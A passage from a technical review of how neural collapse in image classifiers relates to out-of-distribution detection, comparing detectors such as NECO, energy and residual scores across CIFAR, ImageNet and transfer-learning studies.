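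Architecture alone doesn't determine how well a detector works. ViT-B and DeiT-B are nearly the same network, but the ratio's AUROC differs between them by 31 points. Results also vary between three teams that all used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With iNaturalist as OOD data, the energy score had an AUROC of 50.9% in Ben Ammar and colleagues' tests, 90.5% in Peng and colleagues' and 91.3% in the CORE tests. Different training recipes are the most likely reason, although the teams may also have computed the score differently.

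In a more systematic study, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted six OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. For each setting, they identified the group of best-performing scores that had no statistically significant differences between them.

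On the VGG-13 networks, scores based on the classifier's outputs, such as energy and the largest class score, did best on near OOD data, while scores based on distances to class means or decision boundaries did best on far OOD data. NECO was in the top group fairly often, but less often than the leading scores. On the vision transformers, most scores in the top groups measure a residual or the error in reconstructing a feature from principal components.

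These two kinds of network also differed in how far they had collapsed. Under NC3, the distance between the weight vectors and the class means should tend to zero. Depending on the training set, it averaged 0.03 to 0.13 on the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 on the transformers. The poor alignment in the transformers is consistent with the wide alignment gaps that CORE found in transformers, though CORE tested different networks, trained on ImageNet.

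The transformers' weak collapse seems to conflict with Ben Ammar and colleagues, who report that their fine-tuned ViT-B had much lower values than their ResNet-18 on all their collapse metrics, which indicates stronger collapse. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different convolutional networks and fine-tuning recipes. We therefore can't say that vision transformers in general are more or less collapsed than convolutional networks.

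Only the transformers were pretrained, so comparing them with the VGG-13 networks can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore also looked within each group for a link between collapse and detector rankings. For every pair of network configurations, they computed how much the collapse metrics differed and how much the rankings differed, then correlated the two. The correlation was 0.70 for the transformers and 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for VGG-13 networks trained with three different methods.

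Architecture and pretraining can't explain these correlations, because neither varies within a group. Classification performance doesn't fully explain them either, since they remained significant in all four groups after correction for it. They remained significant in three groups after a further correction for the training set. Collapse therefore appears to be related to which detectors work best, though Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that the relation may not be causal.

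They then tested whether collapse metrics can predict which detection scores will work well on a new network. They trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18. They measured how much higher the error of the best shortlisted score was than that of the best of all 22.

| Choice of detectors | Near OOD | Mid OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
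| Best single score for all networks | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cut the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with the best single score, though much of this comes from having eight attempts instead of one. Compared with a random shortlist, the reduction was 36% on near and mid OOD and 65% on far OOD. On fine-tuned vision transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist did no better than a random one, so the link between collapse and the best detector seems to differ between families of networks.

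In this study, residual scores ranked highest in the weakly collapsed transformers. If collapse made OOD features orthogonal to the class subspace, one might expect residual scores to rank highest in the most collapsed networks. But the rankings only compare scores with each other, so residual scores could detect more OOD images in collapsed networks and still rank lower there because other scores improve even more. Pretraining could also give the transformers useful directions outside the class subspace, whether or not they collapse.

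Another of their experiments shows that much of the information that separates ID from OOD data lies within the leading principal components. They projected the VGG-13 features onto those components before computing the scores, which removes most of what lies outside the class subspace. Three of the leading scores improved in 70% to 80% of comparisons. This doesn't rule out orthogonal OOD features, because the projection would move such a feature to the global mean, where it would still look unlike any training class.

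## Related classes and shifted images of known classes

The case for orthogonality is weakest for OOD inputs that resemble the training data, such as a blurred image of a dog, or a wolf shown to a network trained on dogs but not wolves. If the feature vector of such an image were orthogonal to every class mean, the network would have failed to capture what the image shares with the training classes.

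### What recognition requires

In a fully collapsed network whose last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector orthogonal to the class subspace gives every class the same score. If the network correctly classifies a blurred image of a dog, that image's feature vector therefore can't be exactly orthogonal to the subspace.

The feature of a correctly classified shifted image can still be nearly orthogonal to the training classes' subspace, because the predicted class depends on the direction of the part inside the subspace and not on its length. For example, if a feature has a part of length 0.1 inside the subspace, pointing towards the dog class, and a part of length 1 outside it, the angle between the feature and the subspace is about 84 degrees. The network still labels the image a dog, though with less confidence. High accuracy on shifted images therefore rules out exact orthogonality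 but is compatible with almost any other angle.

The mean OOD feature is even less informative here. If equally many blurred images of every class land exactly on their class means, their average is the ID global mean, so they would pass the centred test of orthogonality even though the network recognises them perfectly. A more useful test would take the cosine between the centred means of each class's blurred and ordinary images. For dogs, this cosine would be near 1 if the network recognises the blurred images and near 0 if their mean has become orthogonal to the dog direction.

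### CIFAR-10 images in a CIFAR-100 network

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested NECO on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as a related OOD dataset and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, as an unrelated one. NECO's AUROC was 70.26% on CIFAR-10 and 88.57% on SVHN. The table compares NECO with other detectors on the same network.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
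|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | share of the feature in the leading components | 70.26% | 88.57% |
| Null space analysis | share in the span of the weight vectors | 70.32% | 88.44% |
| Residual | length outside the leading components | 45.99% | 72.52% |
| Largest class score | class scores | 75.44% | 77.24% |
| Energy | class scores | 75.25% | 76.40% |

Detectors that use a subspace do 18 to 27 points worse on the related classes, while detectors that use only the class scores do 1 to 2 points worse. One would expect this if features of related classes lie largely in the directions that ID features occupy. Part of NECO's gap could come from tuning, since it used a different number of components for each OOD dataset. But null space analysis, which takes its subspace from the classifier's weights, has almost the same gap. The residual's AUROC is below 50%, so CIFAR-10 images tended to have slightly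 shorter residuals than new images of the training classes.

Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to shared labels, wrongly stating that the labels of CIFAR-100 include all those of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has none of the CIFAR-10 labels, which are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its closest label is pickup truck. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026 poster) also describes the two sets of classes as disjoint.

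Resemblance is a better explanation. CIFAR-100 contains wolves, foxes, leopards, cattle, buses and streetcars, which look like several CIFAR-10 classes. Both datasets also contain similar small photographs from the same larger collection, whereas SVHN contains cropped house numbers. Computing the AUROC for each CIFAR-10 class could separate these two influences. If the resemblance between classes is responsible, trucks and dogs should be harder to detect than frogs.

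The vision transformer's results are also evidence against shared labels as the explanation. The ViT-B that Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of 95.17% on CIFAR-10, which has related classes, only 1.5 points below its 96.65% on SVHN. If the datasets shared labels, a more accurate network should be worse at flagging the shared classes, because it would place them more reliably on their class means. The ViT-B is much more accurate than the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (92.16% against 78.59%), yet it flags CIFAR-10 far better. Its pretraining on about 21,000 classes may have taught it to separate dogs from wolves before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Its detection score also includes the largest class score, so the higher AUROC doesn't establish a larger angle between CIFAR-10 and the training classes.

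Swapping the datasets makes detection easier. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 86.61% on CIFAR-100 and 95.92% on SVHN. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are equally similar whichever set is used for training, so the difference must come from the networks. A network trained on a hundred classes has a class subspace of up to 99 dimensions instead of 9, so an unseen animal can share more directions with the known classes. It also classifies its own test images less accurately, which makes detection harder for any method.

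### Shifted images of ImageNet classes

Ben Ammar and colleagues also ran NECO on three datasets that contain only known ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set meant to match the original. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of the classes in other styles. The table gives the AUROC for their ViT-B. A higher value means that NECO better separates the shifted images from ordinary ones.

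| Shifted images | NECO | Largest class score alone | Null space analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.69% | 58.71% | 54.63% |
| ImageNet-C | 73.48% | 73.64% | 63.42% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.45% | 86.65% | 79.82% |

Ben Ammar and colleagues call the ViT's performance on covariate shift limited. Whether a low AUROC is a failure depends on the detector's purpose, since a user may not want to reject images that the network still classifies correctly. ImageNet-V2 closely resembles the original test set, so an AUROC near 50%, the level of random guessing, is reasonable there.

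These figures provide little evidence about angles. For the ViT-B, NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest class score, and on all three datasets the product does no better than that score alone, so the class scores can explain the whole result. This ViT-B may also have no direction that is orthogonal to all its class means.

The low values for ImageNet-V2 are more informative than the high ones for ImageNet-R. If most ImageNet-V2 features had turned sharply away from the directions of ID features, null space analysis should have separated them from ordinary images, but it barely did. The high values for ImageNet-R could equally come from a change in angle, lower class scores or shorter features. ImageNet-R also covers only 200 of the thousand classes, so its images differ from the ordinary test images in their mix of classes as well as in style.

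Separate histograms of the ratio alone for correctly and incorrectly classified images would be more useful. If only the misclassified renditions had low ratios, near-orthogonality would accompany a failure to recognise the object. If the correctly classified ones also had low ratios, the network would represent the unusual style in directions outside the class subspace while still recognising the object.

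### What happens as the shift grows

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured both the length and the direction of features as known classes became harder to recognise. They found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's outputs tend towards a constant. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer the network could give without looking at the input:

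$$f^*_{\mathrm{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i) .$$

For a classifier trained on equally common classes, this answer gives every class the same probability.

To measure the size of a shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training data from the shifted data. Its average confidence on the shifted data is about 0.5 if it cannot tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They used eight training datasets, covering images and text, and three loss functions, with five training runs each. They computed each input's distance from the constant before averaging, so confident predictions for different classes could not cancel. The outputs generally came closer to the constant as the shift grew.

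The text result is weaker evidence than the image results. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted product reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on ordinary data, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

They then looked for the cause inside two image networks, giving rotated digits to a network trained on MNIST and noisy images to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They first divided the average of $\|W\phi(x)\|^2$ over shifted inputs by its average over training inputs, where $\phi(x)$ is an input's features at some layer and $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the shift grew. By itself, the fall could come from shorter feature vectors or from a change in their angle to the weights.

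The second measurement isolates direction:

$$\frac{\|V_{\mathrm{top}}^\top\phi(x)\|^2}{\|\phi(x)\|^2} .$$

The columns of $V_{\mathrm{top}}$ are the leading right singular vectors of $W$, the input directions that $W$ amplifies most. The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace these columns span. This fraction also tended to fall as the shift grew, so the angle tended to widen. Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-R and on sketches, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

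This is evidence that, as shifts become more severe, single features and not just their average become more orthogonal to the directions the network uses. However, the graphs show a relative decline, not an approach to a right angle. The angle measurement also covers only one selected layer per network, which may not be the one before the classifier. Finally, the graphs compare mild and severe shifts in trained networks, so they don't show that training makes the features of a given shifted image more orthogonal.

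Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of trained networks. The weights and the features of training images concentrate in overlapping low-dimensional subspaces, and the features of shifted images overlap less with those subspaces. Each layer therefore passes on a weaker signal for shifted images, until the network's additive constants determine most of the output. These constants pass through the remaining layers and produce an output close to the optimal constant solution.

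Their theorem supports only part of this explanation. It applies to deep ReLU networks with two classes and no bias terms. For each layer, it identifies a single direction and proves that if OOD features have a small component along that direction on average, the network's final output is small, up to a term that depends on the network's depth. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that OOD features do have a small component along it, on the grounds that training never optimises the network for such inputs. Like the theorem in *NECO*, this one assumes a form of orthogonality and derives its consequences.

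Some inputs behave in the opposite way. Adversarial digits, altered to mislead an MNIST network, had longer features than ordinary digits and outputs further from the constant. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimates age moved towards the constant. Adding impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, made the features longer and moved the predictions away from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

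If that is right, how close an image's feature vector lies to the class subspace depends less on how unusual the image looks than on whether it triggers the features the network relies on. An unseen animal with fur and four legs would trigger many of them, so its feature vector should lie closer to the subspace than that of an equally unfamiliar image without fur or legs.

### Recovering the class from corrupted images

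Some of the change in angle may come from a displacement that all the corrupted images share. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (CVPR 2026) studies how to adjust a trained network to unlabelled test images as they arrive. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, an unadjusted network classified 57.39% of images correctly on average. Its accuracy ranged from 33.69% under Gaussian noise to 89.00% under changed brightness.

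The simplest adjustment keeps all the learned weights and replaces the means and variances that batch normalisation stored during training with those of the current test images. This raised average accuracy to 74.03% and accuracy under Gaussian noise to 62.43%, so the same weights could correctly classify many images that the unadjusted network had misclassified. Much of the lost accuracy evidently came from changes in the average and scale of the network's internal values, which the adjustment corrects for all the images together.

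If noise adds the same vector to the features of every image, and that vector lies outside the class subspace, each feature vector becomes more nearly orthogonal to the subspace, while the differences between the classes stay the same. Computing angles both from the ID global mean and from the mean of the shifted features would reveal such a shift in the last layer, but it would not undo the effects of shifts in earlier layers.

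The paper also tracks alignment during training, using the distance between a feature and its class's weight vector after scaling both to length 1:

$$d_i = \left\| \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|} - \frac{w_{y_i}}{\|w_{y_i}\|} \right\| = \sqrt{2-2\cos\alpha_i} ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the angle between them. The distance fell throughout training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the score of the correct class grew 37.3-fold, mostly because the cosine grew 32.3-fold, while the product of the two lengths grew only 1.2-fold. In a small vision transformer, the cosine grew 4.7-fold and the product of the lengths 2.3-fold. These measurements use training images, so they show how ID features turn towards their weight vectors but not whether corrupted images follow. Computing $d_i$ for the corrupted images at the same checkpoints would address that directly.

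### Collapse on new images and new classes

Unseen classes can also form tight clusters of their own. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse carries over to new images of the training classes and even to new classes. They offer this as the reason why a network trained on one set of classes can learn others from a few examples. Their measure for two classes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ is the class-distance normalised variance,

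$$V_f(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1)+\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\,\|\mu_f(Q_1)-\mu_f(Q_2)\|^2} ,$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ are the mean and variance of a class's features. It is small when both classes are compact relative to the distance between them.

For new images of known classes, Galanti and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$V_f(P_i,P_j) \le \big(V_f(S_i,S_j)+B\big)(1+A)^2 .$$

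Here $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the training images of two classes, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the distributions they are drawn from. The terms $A$ and $B$ measure how far averages over the training images are from the true averages, relative to the distance between the classes. They typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training images per class. For new classes, the argument requires many training classes and assumes that the training and new classes are drawn at random from the same distribution of classes. For a network trained on many animals, wolves might meet this condition, but handwritten digits would not.

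Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) object in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that this is not collapse in the usual sense. On the training set, variation within classes tends to zero as training continues, whatever the number of images. In the bound, $B$ stays positive for a fixed number of images, so variation among new images need not tend to zero even if the training set collapses completely. Hui and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set but not on its test set. More training data strengthened collapse on test images and weakened it on training images.

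Hui and colleagues also give a general argument against full collapse on new images. If every new image landed on the mean of its correct class regardless of the training set's size, a network trained on ten images would contain a classifier as accurate as any classifier could be. A weaker form of collapse requires only that each new image land on one of the class means, possibly the wrong one. They consider this unlikely in ordinary networks, but show how to construct one that achieves it by replacing a trained classifier's features with a vector that has a 1 in the position of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere.

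Hui and colleagues don't discuss unseen classes here, but their construction is a counterexample to the idea that neural collapse implies NC5. If the original network classifies its training images correctly, the new features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly. Yet the new feature of every apple or wolf picture equals the mean of some training class, so no OOD feature is orthogonal to all the class means. The mean OOD feature isn't either, because with ten classes OrthoDev can't fall below 0.1. Ordinary training doesn't produce this network. Still, the example shows that the geometry of the training features doesn't guarantee OOD orthogonality, so any link between the two must depend on how networks learn.

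### When clustered classes can be orthogonal

The variance measure used by Galanti and colleagues is computed only between new classes, so it can be low whether or not those classes are orthogonal to the training classes. Suppose the training classes have means $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and two new classes collapse onto $e_4$ and $e_5$. The new classes then have zero normalised variance and are orthogonal to every training class. If they collapse instead onto the midpoints $(e_1+e_2)/2$ and $(e_2+e_3)/2$, their normalised variance is still zero, but they lie within the span of the training means.

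The first arrangement, in which each of $K$ unseen classes has an independent direction outside the class subspace, requires a feature space with at least $C-1+K$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 dimensions, far more than the $9+100$ needed for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet may have no dimensions left outside the class subspace. Having many training classes therefore helps the argument of Galanti and colleagues but leaves less space for orthogonality.

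The network must also respond to properties that differ between the new classes but not between the training classes. Such responses could remain from the random initial weights or from pretraining. But if a network separates wolves from cattle using muzzle and horn features it learned from the training classes, those features probably differ between the training classes too. The new clusters would then lie at least partly in the class subspace, so clustering that comes from shared features makes orthogonality less likely.

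With weight decay, the two ideas could eventually conflict. The signal-to-noise ratio that Lanzillotta and colleagues use for two unseen classes equals $1/(2V_f)$. Their theory, which assumes orthogonality, predicts that this ratio slowly tends to zero, so $V_f$ should grow without limit. But Galanti and colleagues expect $V_f$ to be small.

The NC1 values that Ben Ammar and colleagues measured for unseen classes partly support each view. The values were high, which suggests that collapse does not generally transfer to such classes. But in networks trained on CIFAR-100, they were lower for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, as expected if collapse transfers better to similar classes. If so, related classes would form clearer clusters and be harder to distinguish from ID data.

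### Does collapse help with new classes?

Galanti and colleagues treat collapse as a reason why features transfer well. Hui and colleagues report the opposite in several experiments, where stronger collapse on the training set went with worse features for a new task. They conclude that neural collapse mainly describes the optimisation of the training loss. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that collapse occurs even when the training labels are random. Collapse therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything that applies to new images.

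Random labels would also be a useful control for NC5. One could train the same architecture on real and on shuffled labels until both networks collapse, then compare the angles between unseen classes and the training classes. If collapse alone produces orthogonality, the unseen classes should be orthogonal in both networks. A difference in the angles would show that what the network learned about the images also matters.

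Recent evidence supports Hui and colleagues on transfer. Chou and colleagues trained five network architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-100 classes. The effective dimension of the CIFAR-10 features, which measures how many directions each class spreads over, was among the best predictors of the classifier's accuracy. Its correlation with that accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across the five architectures, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on CIFAR-10. The plotted correlations and the discussion of "overcompression" suggest that a larger dimension goes with better transfer, although one sentence on the poster links it to failure.

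Chou and colleagues also used these measures to choose between published sets of ImageNet weights. For each of 20 architectures, they predicted whether the older or the newer set would transfer better to nine other datasets. Their predictions were right in 73.02% of cases, compared with 37.22% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

These correlations suggest that variation within the training classes, which complete collapse would remove, helps to separate new classes. That fits the trade-off between detection and transfer that Harun and colleagues found between layers. The correlations don't show whether the new classes lie inside or outside the subspace of the training classes, because a linear classifier can amplify a small but consistent difference in any direction. Even if a feature has 95% of its length inside that subspace, the information that identifies its class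 can be in the remaining part.
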